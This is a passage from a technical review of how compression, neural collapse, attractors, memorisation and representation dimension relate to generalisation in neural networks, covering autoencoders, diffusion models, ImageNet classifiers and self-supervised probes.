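| 10 directions of variance 10 | 10 | 50 bits |

The last two rows show the opposite case, where the dimension falls tenfold but the information stays almost the same.

If the next layer multiplies its weights by ten to make up for the smaller activations, the network without noise computes the same function as before. It therefore generalises equally well, although its mutual information has fallen by 28 bits. Saxe and colleagues give a similar example, a family of linear networks that all compute the same function but have different mutual information. A fall in mutual information can help explain generalisation only if the noise is a real part of the network or if its size depends on the size of the activations.

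### Tight clusters with more information

In *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026) tested whether information compression and geometric compression occur together. They trained about 500 models on five datasets, four of images and one of news articles. They count eight architectures, including fully connected networks, convolutional networks and a transformer, but count DenseNet-121 twice. After training, they measured both kinds of compression in one layer of 64 to 512 neurons in each model.

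For geometric compression, they used a statistic from the research on neural collapse, the late tightening of each class around its mean. For c classes it is

NC = 1/(c(c − 1)) · Σ (Varᵢ + Varⱼ) / ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖²,

summed over all pairs of classes i and j, where μᵢ is the mean of a class and Varᵢ is the average squared distance of its points from that mean. A *small* value therefore means tight, well-separated clusters.

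Half of the set-ups added Gaussian noise to the representation, with a size that the network learned for each input. Their training minimised

I(X;T|Y) + β · (classification loss),

where I(X;T|Y) is the information about the input that remains once one knows the label. Adilova and colleagues varied β from 2 to 1,000. The other set-ups used Gaussian dropout, which multiplies each activation by a random number with an average of 1. Here the researchers kept the noise fixed and added a term to the loss that rewarded tight clusters in some models and discouraged them in others. They also proved that this kind of noise keeps the mutual information finite for a wide range of activation functions. Earlier work had shown this for rectified linear units.

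They ranked the models within each set-up and then calculated the correlations between ranks over all the set-ups of each kind.

| Correlation between | Learned noise, training data | Learned noise, test data | Dropout, training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and NC | −0.75 | −0.83 | −0.46 |
| Accuracy and information | 0.59 | 0.74 | −0.17 |
| Accuracy and NC | −0.89 | −0.88 | −0.05 |

The negative correlations in the first row mean that models with tighter clusters tended to hold more information about the input, the opposite of what one would expect from Goldfeld and colleagues' results. Adilova and colleagues use a simple simulation to show how cluster tightness and information can vary separately. Either tight clusters or strong noise can make the information low, but only tight clusters make NC small. Tight clusters can also hold a lot of information if the noise is even smaller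 than the clusters.

The correlation between information and NC changed sign across three dropout experiments. It was −0.54 for the models that Adilova and colleagues describe as underfitting, 0.27 for the normal ones and 0.37 for the overfitting ones. They conjecture that generalisation is a confounder that affects both clustering and information, and so creates a correlation between them without either causing the other. They leave testing this to future work.

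Part of the pattern has simpler explanations. With learned noise, a low β makes the network add noise and puts less weight on classification, which lowers the mutual information and scatters the clusters. The correlation between β and NC was −0.99 on the training data, so this one setting accounted for almost all the variation in clustering. The change of sign is also hard to interpret, because the underfitting models were trained on CIFAR-100 and the other two groups used a different architecture. Still, the results show that one can't use low mutual information as a sign of tight clusters, or the reverse.

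### Neural collapse as the cause of both

Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, argue for a much closer connection. They derive both the loss of information and grokking from the tightening of the classes. In grokking, a network starts to do well on new data long after it has fitted its training data.

They first divide all representations by the length of the longest one, so that shrinking every activation makes no difference. Let v be the average squared distance of a representation from the mean of its class, over all possible data and not just the training set. With two classes, suppose that both class means lie at a distance m on the correct side of the classifier's boundary. Then

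error on new data ≤ 1 / (1 + m²/v).

If m is 0.5, reducing v from 0.25 to 0.01 lowers this limit from 50% to 3.8%. The same quantity limits the information about the input that is irrelevant to the label. If noise of variance s is added to the rescaled representation, then

I(X;T|Y) ≤ v / (2s ln 2) bits.

With s = 0.01, the same reduction in v lowers this limit from 18 bits to 0.7.

Neither formula involves the training set, where neural collapse is usually measured. Sakamoto and Sato prove that the variance within a class in the training data differs from its true value by an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. They build on the proof by Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues that weight decay leads to neural collapse. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, fitting the training data takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η, while the theory allows a number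 proportional to 1/(λη) for the variance within classes to shrink. Weight decay that is ten times weaker can therefore delay this shrinkage, and the improvement on new data that comes with it, about tenfold.

To test this, they trained a network with three hidden layers of 200 neurons on MNIST. It fitted the training digits early, while unseen digits of the same class were still widely scattered. Later the unseen digits also drew together, and by step 100,000 test accuracy had reached 88%. In every run, the variance within classes fell when test accuracy rose, not when the network fitted its training data. Stronger weight decay made both changes happen sooner. The estimated irrelevant information also fell, though it lagged slightly behind with the strongest weight decay. These estimates are rough because the researchers first compressed the variables to four dimensions. Some came out negative,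 which is impossible for true mutual information.

This is better evidence for a link between compression and generalisation than the original two phases, and it comes from hidden layers of constant width. But the starting weights were eight times their usual size, a choice taken from earlier work on grokking. The formulas also give only upper limits, so they guarantee a low error when the classes are tight and the class means are on the correct side of the boundary, but they don't rule out a low error when the classes are spread out. v is a variance, not a dimension, so it can fall while the participation ratio within the class stays the same.

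Sakamoto and Sato also discuss a competing study by Han and colleagues, in which neural collapse appeared well before generalisation. They reply that the study's measure combined the spread within classes with the distance between classes, which already grows while the network fits its training data. They say only the spread within classes changes at the same time as test accuracy.

The two sets of results are less contradictory than they look. Sakamoto and Sato follow one network through training with noise of a fixed relative size, so the upper limit on irrelevant information falls as the classes tighten. Adilova and colleagues compare trained networks, some of which could reduce their own noise as their clusters tightened. This difference explains the dropout results less well, because dropout noise also had a fixed relative size, but the correlation was also weaker for dropout.

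### Networks that lose no information

Reversible networks are a direct test of whether a network must lose information to generalise. A reversible block splits its input into two halves, a and b, and computes

a′ = a + F(b) and b′ = b + G(a′),

where F and G are ordinary small networks. One can recover the input exactly by first calculating b = b′ − G(a′) and then a = a′ − F(b). The width stays constant, and no choice of F and G can make the block merge two different inputs.

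Adilova and colleagues note that reversible residual networks have very limited capacity for neural collapse but still generalise as well as the best comparable networks. Hidden layers therefore don't have to discard information for a network to do well on new data. The final classifier still reduces each input to one label, but so does every classifier, including those that generalise badly.

Like other invertible layers, a few reversible blocks in a row can still lower the participation ratio, because they can stretch some directions more than others. The success of reversible networks is therefore evidence against the idea that generalisation requires losing information, but it does not show whether using fewer linear dimensions helps generalisation.

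### Autoencoders and deep belief networks

For an autoencoder, the information bottleneck objective loses its meaning. The target Y is the input itself, so the objective becomes

I(X;T) − β I(T;X) = (1 − β) I(X;T).

If β is below 1, the best representation discards all information about the input, and if β is above 1, it keeps as much as possible. Keeping an intermediate amount is not optimal in either case, because every part of the input is relevant to reconstructing it.

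*Understanding Autoencoders with Information Theoretic Concepts* (Yu and Príncipe, 2018) compared each layer's information about the input with its information about the reconstruction. The MNIST autoencoders had layers of 1,000, 500 and 250 neurons, a code of 2 to 36 neurons, and then the first three layers in reverse order. The curves of these two quantities changed pattern when the code had about 12 or 13 neurons, which is close to other estimates of the digits' intrinsic dimension. With larger codes, the information first rose and then partly fell.

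The entropy of the 36-neuron code started to fall once the reconstructions were good, and the clusters of digits shrank even though training used no labels. The entropy of the two-neuron code kept rising. This is some support for the idea that an autoencoder with more capacity than it needs compresses its data, but the 36-neuron code was still much narrower than the input. In the first hidden layer, which was wider than the input, the activations of the neurons examined hardly changed over the last five-sixths of training. A classifier trained on the 36-neuron codes was most accurate near the point where the entropy started to fall, so the later compression did not improve its accuracy.

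Yu and Príncipe say that "compression" is not the right word for training that minimises squared error. Their entropy values depend strongly on a smoothing setting, which they chose because the results matched the visible spread of the codes. Other settings changed the values but not the general trend.

In the deep belief network behind the 2019 conjecture, mutual information is finite without added noise because the neurons switch on and off at random. Each layer receives only the random pattern from the layer below, so a single upward pass can only lose information about the image. This would also happen with untrained weights, so it does not show that training compresses the data. In Xie and Marsili's narrowing networks, training kept apart images that random weights had merged, which suggests that training reduces compression.

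However, Schilling and colleagues calculated the GDV from averages over 1,000 passes. Suppose a neuron switches on with probability 0.55 for one image and 0.45 for another, and both images are equally likely. One pass gives 0.007 bits about which image it was, while the average of 1,000 passes gives about 0.99 bits. They therefore measured separation in representations that contain far more information about the image than the network transmits from layer to layer in a single pass.

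## Autoencoders that compress onto their training examples

Reversible networks can generalise without discarding any information about their inputs. In contrast, some autoencoders reproduce their training examples perfectly but discard almost everything about new inputs. Their layers can compress strongly without being narrow, and this compression makes them fail on new data.

### What generalisation means without labels

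An autoencoder can pass a test of reconstruction error on new inputs by copying them, without having learned anything, as Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2019) point out in *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*. They suggest testing whether the network can restore damaged training examples. A network that copies its input fails this test, though a network can pass it by merely storing its training examples.

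Removing noise from new inputs is a better test because both kinds of network fail it. A network that copies its input leaves the noise in place, and a network that has only stored its training images outputs one of them instead of the new image.

### Fixed points and attractors

An autoencoder's output has the same format as its input, so one can feed the output back in repeatedly. An input that comes out unchanged is a fixed point. A fixed point is an attractor if all nearby inputs move towards it as the process repeats. The inputs that end up at an attractor form its basin of attraction.

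The Jacobian J at the fixed point shows whether this happens. For a small deviation δ,

f(x + δ) ≈ x + Jδ,

so after k passes the deviation is about Jᵏδ. If all the singular values of J are below 1, each pass shortens it. If the largest is 0.5, less than a thousandth of the deviation remains after ten passes. Radhakrishnan and colleagues use a weaker condition, which is also sufficient: all the eigenvalues must be below 1 in absolute value. The deviation can then grow before it shrinks. If J has rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5), both eigenvalues are 0.5, but the deviation (0, 1) becomes ten times longer on the first pass. After twenty passes it has almost disappeared.

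Reproducing an example perfectly does not make it an attractor. Radhakrishnan and colleagues worked this out for a network with one hidden layer and a single training example of length 1, assuming that the starting weights are aligned with the example and equal for all neurons. If φ is the activation function and v is the weight that each neuron gives to the example, the only non-zero eigenvalue of J is

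λ = vφ′(v) / φ(v).

With two sigmoid neurons and starting weights of 1, training ends at v ≈ 0.93 and λ ≈ 0.26. Each pass through the network then removes about three quarters of any deviation along the example's direction and all deviation in other directions. A network with v = −2 and suitable output weights also reproduces the example exactly, but its λ is about −1.76, so applying it repeatedly moves nearby inputs away from the example. Whether the example is an attractor therefore depends on which zero-error solution training finds.

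Contraction is not a sign of learning either. Berlyand, Sarapin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Randomly initialized autoencoders* that some untrained networks pull every input to zero. Their result covers deep networks with rectified linear units and no bias terms, whose layers all have the same width except one, which is slightly or much narrower. If the variance of the random weights is below 1 divided by the width, zero is very likely to be the only attractor.

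### Storing hundreds of images

Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained an autoencoder with ten layers of 1,024 neurons on 500 small ImageNet photographs until the error fell below 10⁻⁸. All 500 photographs became attractors, although the training objective did not penalise large weights or sensitivity to the input. The researchers then applied the network repeatedly, starting from 40,000 new photographs and 20,000 images of random noise, and found no other attractors. Other networks stored 2,000 MNIST digits and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images.

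They also trained networks of different sizes on 100 MNIST digits and counted how many became attractors.

| Hidden layers | Width 128 | Width 256 | Width 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 2 | 8 | 24 |
| 21 | 56 | 68 | 75 |
| 31 | 92 | 90 | 99 |

Each network's hidden layers all have the same width, so the extra layers strengthen the contraction without narrowing the network further. This resembles the 2019 conjecture, except that the network contracts towards individual training images.

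*Associative Memory in Iterated Overparameterized Sigmoid Autoencoders* (Jiang and Pehlevan, 2020) analyses sigmoid networks of infinite width. Several training examples can be attractors under certain conditions, and the largest eigenvalue of the network's input-output Jacobian falls below 1 in absolute value as the norm of the inputs increases.

We can infer little from attractors about how much a network compresses in a single pass. If J multiplies every deviation by 0.99, one pass almost copies the input, but 500 passes remove more than 99% of the deviation. Radhakrishnan and colleagues saw something similar on MNIST, where one pass could leave a test digit looking almost unchanged while many passes turned it into a training digit.

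Such a network might help with classification. Radhakrishnan and colleagues conjecture that each basin of attraction roughly contains the inputs closest to one training example. A new digit would then usually end up at a training digit of the same class, keeping its label but losing its individual shape.

### Copying or a constant output

*Identity Crisis* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2019) trained networks to reproduce a single MNIST image, a handwritten 7. Two simple functions fit this task perfectly. The identity function copies every input, and a constant function always outputs the same 7. None of the networks had narrow layers, so they could all have learned the identity function.

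The outcome depended on depth and architecture. Convolutional networks with up to about five layers learned to copy new images fairly accurately, apart from errors at the edges. Networks of intermediate depth behaved like edge detectors, and those with 20 layers output the 7 for almost any input. Mapping every input to a single point, as a constant function does, is the most extreme compression possible. It happened even though the hidden layers were 128 times as wide as the input, with 128 channels at full resolution, or about 100,000 activations for an image of 784 pixels.

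Fully connected networks behaved differently. The deeper ones also tended towards a constant output, but those with one layer produced noise for unfamiliar images. For a linear layer with weights W and a training image x̂, the gradient of the squared error is (W − I)x̂x̂ᵀ. Training therefore changes only the network's response to the part of an input that lies along x̂. The final network computes

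f(x) = x∥ + Rx⊥,

where x∥ is the part of x along the training image, x⊥ is the rest and R is the matrix of random starting weights. It copies the first part correctly and scrambles the second.

To see where the deep convolutional networks lost information, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues classified MNIST digits using the representations in each layer. In an untrained 20-layer network, the representations were useless to their simple classifier after the sixth layer. Training on the single digit improved the early layers slightly, but not enough to connect the input with the output. This suggests that the random starting weights caused much of the compression and that training failed to undo it. (The classifier compares representations by their similarity, so it may miss information in another form.)

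More data changed the result. With 60,000 training digits, a 20-layer convolutional network learned to copy its input well, even when the images were not digits. Fully connected networks with one and ten layers reproduced new digits but failed on other kinds of image. Depth therefore tends to push a network towards a constant output, but enough training examples can overcome this.

### Narrow codes can also fail

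Autoencoders with narrow codes can fail in similar ways. Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models*, trained 30 convolutional autoencoders on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR, with codes of 2 to 512 numbers. They repeatedly decoded and re-encoded each code until it settled at an attractor, then compared the decoded attractors with the training images. With codes of 2 to 16 numbers, the attractors looked more like training images and the error on test images was higher. In networks that generalised well, the attractors spanned more directions.

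The same pattern appeared during training. An MNIST autoencoder with a code of 128 numbers started with one attractor and gained more as its test error fell.

Fumero and colleagues describe the early phase and the narrow networks as memorising, but their evidence is weaker than the evidence for the 500 stored photographs. They measured the cosine similarity between each attractor and the closest training image, which can be high even when the attractor is a blurry, typical digit. Their narrow networks also did not fit the training data well, so they may have stored a few rough prototypes rather than exact copies. In either case, stronger compression went with worse reconstruction of new images.

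### Memorisation in diffusion models

Diffusion models, which many image generators use, rely on a denoising autoencoder. They start from random noise and remove a little of it at a time until an image appears. A good denoiser shrinks its input along directions where noise dominates, but with a finite training set, a denoiser that memorises the training images achieves the lowest training error.

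For example, let each "image" be one number, let the training set contain only −1 and 1, and let the noise have a standard deviation of 0.2. The best output for a noisy value y is the average of the two training values, weighted by how likely each is to have produced y:

f(y) = tanh(25y).

This function is almost flat near −1 and 1, so it removes almost all small differences there. At y = 0 its slope is 25. If the true data were spread evenly between −1 and 1, the correct output would be close to y over most of that range, with a slope of about 1. The memorising denoiser contracts strongly around its training examples but stretches the space between them. Measuring its Jacobian only at training examples would miss the stretching.

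In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) studied when real denoisers memorise. They trained convolutional networks with 7.6 million parameters on 1 to 100,000 photographs of faces, reduced to 80 by 80 pixels. Networks trained on up to 100 faces generated near-copies of them. With 1,000, the generated faces resembled training images but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the networks denoised new faces and training faces equally well.

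They also trained two networks on separate sets of faces, then generated a face with each, starting from the same noise. With small training sets, each network generated a face from its own set. With 100,000 faces each, both generated nearly the same new face, so the result hardly depended on which faces were in the training set.

The transition between memorising and generalising depends on the sizes of both the model and the dataset. Buchanan and colleagues describe how the share of memorised images falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the dataset grows and the model stays the same size. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) compares the training loss of an ideal generalising denoiser with the loss of a smaller one that memorises only some of the data. The point at which memorising gives the lower loss accurately predicted the transition in experiments on artificial data.

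### Dimension on both sides of the transition

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, compared the hidden layers of memorising and generalising denoisers. They trained a network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units on either 5 or 10,000 images of faces. With 5 images, individual neurons stored whole training images in their weights, and each image mainly activated the neuron that stored it. With 10,000, the weights reflected common patterns of variation and each image activated many neurons.

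The theory shows that both solutions are local minima of the training loss, but it assumes that the images fall into clearly separated groups. The experiment also changed weight decay along with the number of faces, making it 100 times stronger for the memorising network. However, the same contrast appeared in three large diffusion models. Activation was spread less evenly across neurons for a random memorised image than for a random new one 98.7% of the time in Stable Diffusion 1.4, 99.5% in a model trained on ImageNet and 99.8% in one trained on CIFAR-10.

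The participation ratio could be misleading here, because a network can store every image separately and still have a very high dimension across the training set. For example, if 1,000 training images each activate a single, different neuron equally strongly, the covariance matrix has 999 equal non-zero eigenvalues and the participation ratio is 999.

The Jacobian shows the compression around each image. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that its rank was very low near memorised images and that its main direction was the stored image. Their small network has no additive constants, so doubling the input doubles the output. This means the network still responds to changes in overall brightness, so the rank can't fall to zero.

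A different Jacobian of the same network can have a high rank. Many diffusion models predict the noise instead of the clean image. If f(y) is the predicted clean image and s is the standard deviation of the noise, the predicted noise is (y − f(y))/s, and its Jacobian is

(I − J)/s.

If f always returns the same stored image, J is zero and this second Jacobian has full rank. Jaziri, Mundt and colleagues (2026) discuss this case in *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories*. They trained a model on 4,096 faces and followed its noise-prediction Jacobian while it generated images. One singular value first became much larger than the rest, and then the others caught up. Both changes were stronger for memorised images. Their detector therefore treats a *high* rank at the end of generation as a sign of memorisation. In their standard diffusion model, it ranked a memorised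 image above a new one 95.6% of the time.

A model can also memorise only part of an image. *JaRS* (2026) calculates the full Jacobian of a denoiser for images with memorised watermarks. Each row sum shows how one output value responds when all the input values rise equally. For images that the model had not memorised, the sums were close to 1, as in a filter that averages nearby pixels. They were also close to 1 for the background behind a memorised watermark, but they distinguished watermark pixels from non-memorised ones almost perfectly. A single rank for the whole image would combine memorised and non-memorised pixels.

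### Along the data surface or across it

Whether contraction helps generalisation depends on its direction. Like Jacot's lowest-rank autoencoder, a good denoiser preserves differences along the surface on which the data lie and removes differences perpendicular to it. A denoiser that memorises its training images also contracts along the surface, so it merges new images with the training images.

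Kadkhodaie and colleagues tested this with 80-by-80-pixel images of disks that varied in horizontal and vertical position, size, brightness and background brightness. These images lie on a five-dimensional surface in a 6,400-dimensional space. At low noise, the ideal Jacobian has five singular values close to 1, for the directions along the surface, and 6,395 close to 0. The table compares this with three other possible maps.

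| Map near one disk | Directions kept along the surface | Directions kept across it | Local rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the input | 5 | 6,395 | 6,400 |
| Ideal denoiser | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Keeps the wrong directions | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Always returns the same disk | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third maps have the same local rank, but the third loses three properties of the disk and lets some noise through. The map whose output does not depend on its input has the lowest rank.

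After the network was trained on 100,000 disks, its five strongest directions closely matched the ideal ones. It also kept wave-like patterns along the edge of the disk and in the background, and kept more of them as the noise decreased. It therefore contracted too little across the surface, and its denoising was good but not optimal.

The additional directions seem to come partly from the architecture. When Kadkhodaie and colleagues rearranged the pixels of every face in the same way, the network was much worse at denoising them, although the rearranged faces contained the same information. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) finds further evidence that convolutional denoisers favour wave-like patterns, but transformers do not appear to.

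For real photographs, nobody knows the exact directions of the data surface, so researchers can't sort the Jacobian's directions as they can for disks. Training two networks on separate images avoids part of this problem. If both networks remove the same noise and preserve the same details, neither is relying on memorised examples, but they may still share a bias from their architecture.

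## Whether lower-dimensional networks generalise better

If compression explains generalisation, networks that use fewer dimensions should do better on new data. Researchers have compared dimension with accuracy in hundreds of trained networks, and lower dimension accompanied higher accuracy in some comparisons and lower accuracy in others. The studies measured different kinds of dimension in different layers, and they used different kinds of new data. In same-task testing, a network classifies unseen examples of the classes it has learned. In new-task testing, researchers freeze the network and train only a linear classifier (a linear probe) to recognise other classes from its representations.

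### Intrinsic dimension and test accuracy

The best-known evidence for a link comes from Ansuini and colleagues' study of 14 ImageNet classifiers. They used TwoNN to estimate the dimension of each network's last-hidden-layer representations of about 2,000 training images. They then compared it with the network's top-5 error, which is how often the correct class is missing from its five best guesses for a test image. The correlation was 0.94, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The dimension ranged from about 12 in ResNet-152, which made the fewest errors, to about 25 in AlexNet, which made the most. Among the five ResNets alone, the correlation was 0.99.

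These five ResNets differ mainly in depth, which could improve accuracy and lower the dimension separately. Networks with higher test accuracy also tend to fit their training images better, so dimension could correlate with test accuracy without correlating with the generalisation gap.

TwoNN may also have partly measured class separation. With 2,000 images from 1,000 classes, an image's nearest neighbour may be the only other image of its class, while the second nearest belongs to a different class. A network that places images of the same class closer together then increases the ratio of the second distance to the first, which lowers the dimension estimate. If the logarithm of this ratio averages 0.05, the estimate is 20. Raising the average to 0.10 for half of the images would lower the estimate to 13, and this drop equals a large part of the difference between AlexNet and ResNet-152.

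Ansuini and colleagues compared networks trained on correct and shuffled MNIST labels, which avoids the problem of comparing different architectures. With shuffled labels, the dimension of the network's representations rose in the later layers instead of falling, and the network fitted all its training images but did no better than chance on new ones. But shuffling also changes the task, because the network must separate digits that look almost identical. That may take more dimensions whether or not dimension affects generalisation.

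Less extreme label errors give a similar result. According to *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026), Ma and colleagues found that final-layer dimension fell steadily during training with clean labels, while test accuracy rose. With noisy labels, the dimension fell and then rose as the network overfitted, while test accuracy rose and then fell. Ansuini and colleagues found that the last-layer dimension of a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 also dropped early and then slowly rose, but without much overfitting. A rising dimension is therefore not a reliable sign that a network has begun to memorise.

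In 2024 Konz and Mazurowski wrote that nobody knew whether the link between lower dimension and better generalisation held beyond ImageNet. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) has since compared seven measures that need no labels, using 260 vision models and six datasets of objects, scenes and geospatial images. Intrinsic dimension was the most reliable predictor of accuracy, but its reliability depended on the architecture and the training objective.

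The researchers also found a misleading correlation. The condition number, which is the largest singular value of the table of activations divided by the smallest non-zero one, seemed to predict the accuracy of linear probes. The correlation vanished when they classified images by their nearest neighbours instead. A high condition number had made the probe harder to fit by least squares, but it didn't mean the representation was worse.

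The link looks weaker in language models. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports that better-performing Llama models had lower intrinsic dimension in their last layer, but describes intrinsic dimension as only a weak proxy for generalisation.

### Higher dimension and stronger compression together

Yadav measured the participation ratio instead and found that more accurate image classifiers had *more* dimensions in the last hidden layer. The sample was 52 ImageNet classifiers from 13 families, with accuracies from 58% to 86%. Yadav passed 2,000 images through each network, first from CIFAR-10 and then from ImageNet, and also calculated the total compression,

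C = ln(PR of last layer / PR of first layer),

which is negative if the network compresses. The table gives partial correlations with accuracy. These describe the relationship that remains after removing whatever the number of parameters can predict.

| Quantity | CIFAR-10 images | ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio of the last hidden layer | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| C (negative means compression) | −0.72 | −0.71 |
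| Highest participation ratio in any layer | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Lowest participation ratio in any layer | −0.39 | −0.39 |

More accurate networks thus ended with more dimensions but also compressed more. For example, a hypothetical network A might go from 100 dimensions in its first layer to 20 in its last, while network B goes from 20 to 10. A ends with twice as many dimensions as B, but it compresses by a factor of five and B only by a factor of two. If A is also more accurate, accuracy increases with both the final dimension and the amount of compression, as Yadav found.

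This is possible only because A starts with five times as many dimensions as B. If all networks had the same first-layer dimension, a higher final dimension would always mean less compression, and the two correlations would have the same sign. The first-layer dimension must therefore rise with accuracy, and by a larger factor than the last-layer dimension. Yadav does not separately report the correlation between first-layer dimension and accuracy.

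A high first-layer dimension may just be a feature of newer architectures. The first layer of a convolutional network applies small filters, while the first layer of a vision transformer processes whole patches of the image. Newer families also tend to use better training methods, which could raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to dimension. Controlling for the number of parameters does not remove these differences between families. Networks of the same family also resemble each other, so the 52 networks provide less evidence than 52 independent ones would.

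The correlation had the opposite sign for text. Yadav fine-tuned eight language models, including versions of BERT, to classify the sentiment of sentences as positive or negative. The correlation between last-layer participation ratio and accuracy was −0.96. It was −0.94 for four models on a three-class task.

Yadav also studied 15 language models that predict the next token, and reported a correlation of 0.69 between compression and "representation quality". But the quality measure was the participation ratio of the last layer, which is already part of the formula for C. The experiment didn't measure classification accuracy, so it provides no evidence about generalisation.

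Even for CIFAR-10, whether more accurate networks have more or fewer dimensions depends on which networks one compares. Across 11 architectures trained from scratch, the participation ratio was highest in the most accurate network (4.2, with 95.3% accuracy) and lowest in the least accurate (1.9, with 84.0%). For another experiment, Yadav trained three of the same architectures to only 86–88% accuracy, and their participation ratios were between 9 and 10. In each of these three architectures, the more accurate version had less than half as many dimensions.

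### Noise and projection do not isolate dimension

Yadav used those three networks to argue that the relationship is causal. One intervention added random noise to the last hidden layer's activations after training. Another, projection, kept only the strongest principal components. The table shows the effects of Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 and of keeping nine or eight components.

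| Network | Rise in participation ratio with noise | Accuracy change with noise | With 9 components | With 8 components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 219 | −1.5 points | −0.15 | −2.8 |
| ResNet-34 | 217 | −1.7 points | −0.02 | −2.1 |
| DenseNet-121 | 666 | −75.7 points | +0.03 | −3.2 |

Across the three networks and all noise levels, the change in participation ratio had a correlation of −0.94 with the change in accuracy. Three other kinds of noise gave similar results in ResNet-18. Yadav concludes that a higher dimension causes the loss of accuracy.

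But stronger noise also makes it harder to tell which class an activation came from, and it raises the participation ratio because it spreads over every neuron. Anything else that grows with the noise, such as the layer's total variance, would also correlate with the loss of accuracy. Using several kinds of noise doesn't solve this problem, because each kind has both effects.

The results for ResNet-18 even suggest that the number of dimensions matters little by itself. Its participation ratio rose from 9.8 to about 229, but its accuracy fell by only 1.5 percentage points. If the noise is equally strong in all 512 directions, its total variance must be about five times that of the original activations. But the noise in any single direction has only about 1% of the original total variance, while each of the ten or so main directions of the data has about 10%, so the classifier can still use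 those directions to tell the classes apart.

Rescaling a single neuron and adjusting its outgoing weights to compensate can also change the participation ratio, but every prediction stays the same.

Yadav describes the projection as an improvement in geometry. Keeping 16 components in ResNet-18 lowered the participation ratio from 9.8 to 8.8, but accuracy did not improve. The finished classifier therefore doesn't need the other directions, but this result doesn't show that removing them helps it generalise. All three networks needed nine components, which is the number of directions that ten equally spaced class means span. With eight, the projection probably mixed up some of the classes.

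### Higher rank in self-supervised networks

Some of the best evidence that more dimensions help generalisation comes from one kind of self-supervised network, which learns without labels. The network is trained to represent two altered versions of the same image, such as different crops, similarly. It could do this by giving all images the same representation, so the training objective also has to keep the representations of different images apart. Even then, training may leave many directions in the representation space almost unused, a failure known as dimensional collapse.

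In *RankMe*, Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) proposed using the effective rank to detect this failure. They trained 110 networks with five self-supervised methods and tested them on up to 11 datasets. During training, a small extra network called a projector processes the encoder's output. Researchers discard the projector afterwards. RankMe is the effective rank of the projector's output, calculated from singular values. The linear probes used the encoder's output instead.

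Within each method, networks with a higher rank generally gave more accurate probes, both on ImageNet and on new datasets. The researchers then used RankMe to choose training settings such as the learning rate. On average, the resulting networks were less than half a percentage point worse than networks whose settings were chosen with ImageNet labels.

A high rank was necessary for good performance but did not guarantee it. For one of the methods, the network that performed best on a collection of car photographs did not have the highest rank. Garrido and colleagues also warn against using RankMe to compare different methods, because other things also affect accuracy.

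Garrido and colleagues' theoretical argument is about how well a linear probe can fit the labels. The probe can't create independent directions that are missing from its input, so with too few directions it can't reproduce labels that vary in many independent ways. They prove that a probe's best possible *training* accuracy rises with the rank until the rank exceeds the number of classes. In experiments, they found that test accuracy rose along with training accuracy. A higher rank could therefore improve test accuracy without reducing the generalisation gap.

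Mordacq and colleagues also studied self-supervised image models, but found that models with a lower intrinsic dimension tended to have more accurate probes. They estimated intrinsic dimension on ImageNet with their minimum-spanning-tree method. The trend held on all four datasets used to test the probes: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two collections of plant and animal photographs.

Arputharaj and colleagues suspect that RankMe detects collapse reliably but does not measure quality beyond that, because it counts every direction with high variance, including those that carry no information about the classes. A later measure, LiDAR, addresses part of this problem. According to *IConE* (2026), LiDAR compares the variation between images with the variation between altered versions of one image, and then calculates an effective rank. Directions that mostly reflect the alterations therefore count for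 less.

A version of RankMe for speech had correlated well with later performance, but *Towards Early Prediction of Self-Supervised Speech Model Performance* (2025) points out that the developers of that version had not reported whether the ordinary training loss predicted performance just as well.

### The tunnel effect

Compression in late layers can harm performance on a new task while leaving accuracy on the original task almost unchanged. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained fully connected networks, VGGs and ResNets to classify small images, and then trained a linear probe on each layer. In a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, the probe on layer 7 of 19 reached more than 98% of the network's final accuracy. The later layers, which they call the tunnel, lowered the rank of the representations to about the number of classes. Rank here is the number of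 singular values of the covariance matrix that are larger than a thousandth of the largest.

They then trained probes to recognise ten classes from CIFAR-100 that the network had not been trained on. Accuracy usually peaked just before the tunnel, then fell along with the rank. By grouping its ten familiar classes into tight clusters, the network may discard differences that a new task needs. For example, a network that only has to recognise cats can ignore their breeds.

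The early layers were also enough for the original task in deeper networks. When Masarczyk and colleagues added layers to a fully connected network, the tunnel still began at the fourth layer and became longer. Most of the additional compression therefore did little for accuracy on unseen images from the training classes. The tunnel still mattered, because resetting its weights to their starting values badly damaged the network.

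The effect is less general than these experiments suggest. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, trained 64 networks and 8,604 probes. For each network, they compared how accurately probes classified new datasets from the last hidden layer and from the best layer. By this measure, 39 networks had strong tunnels, 13 medium, 8 weak and 4 negligible. All the networks trained on CIFAR had a tunnel, but most of the eight widely used ImageNet models they tested had none, and the two ResNet-50s had weak ones.

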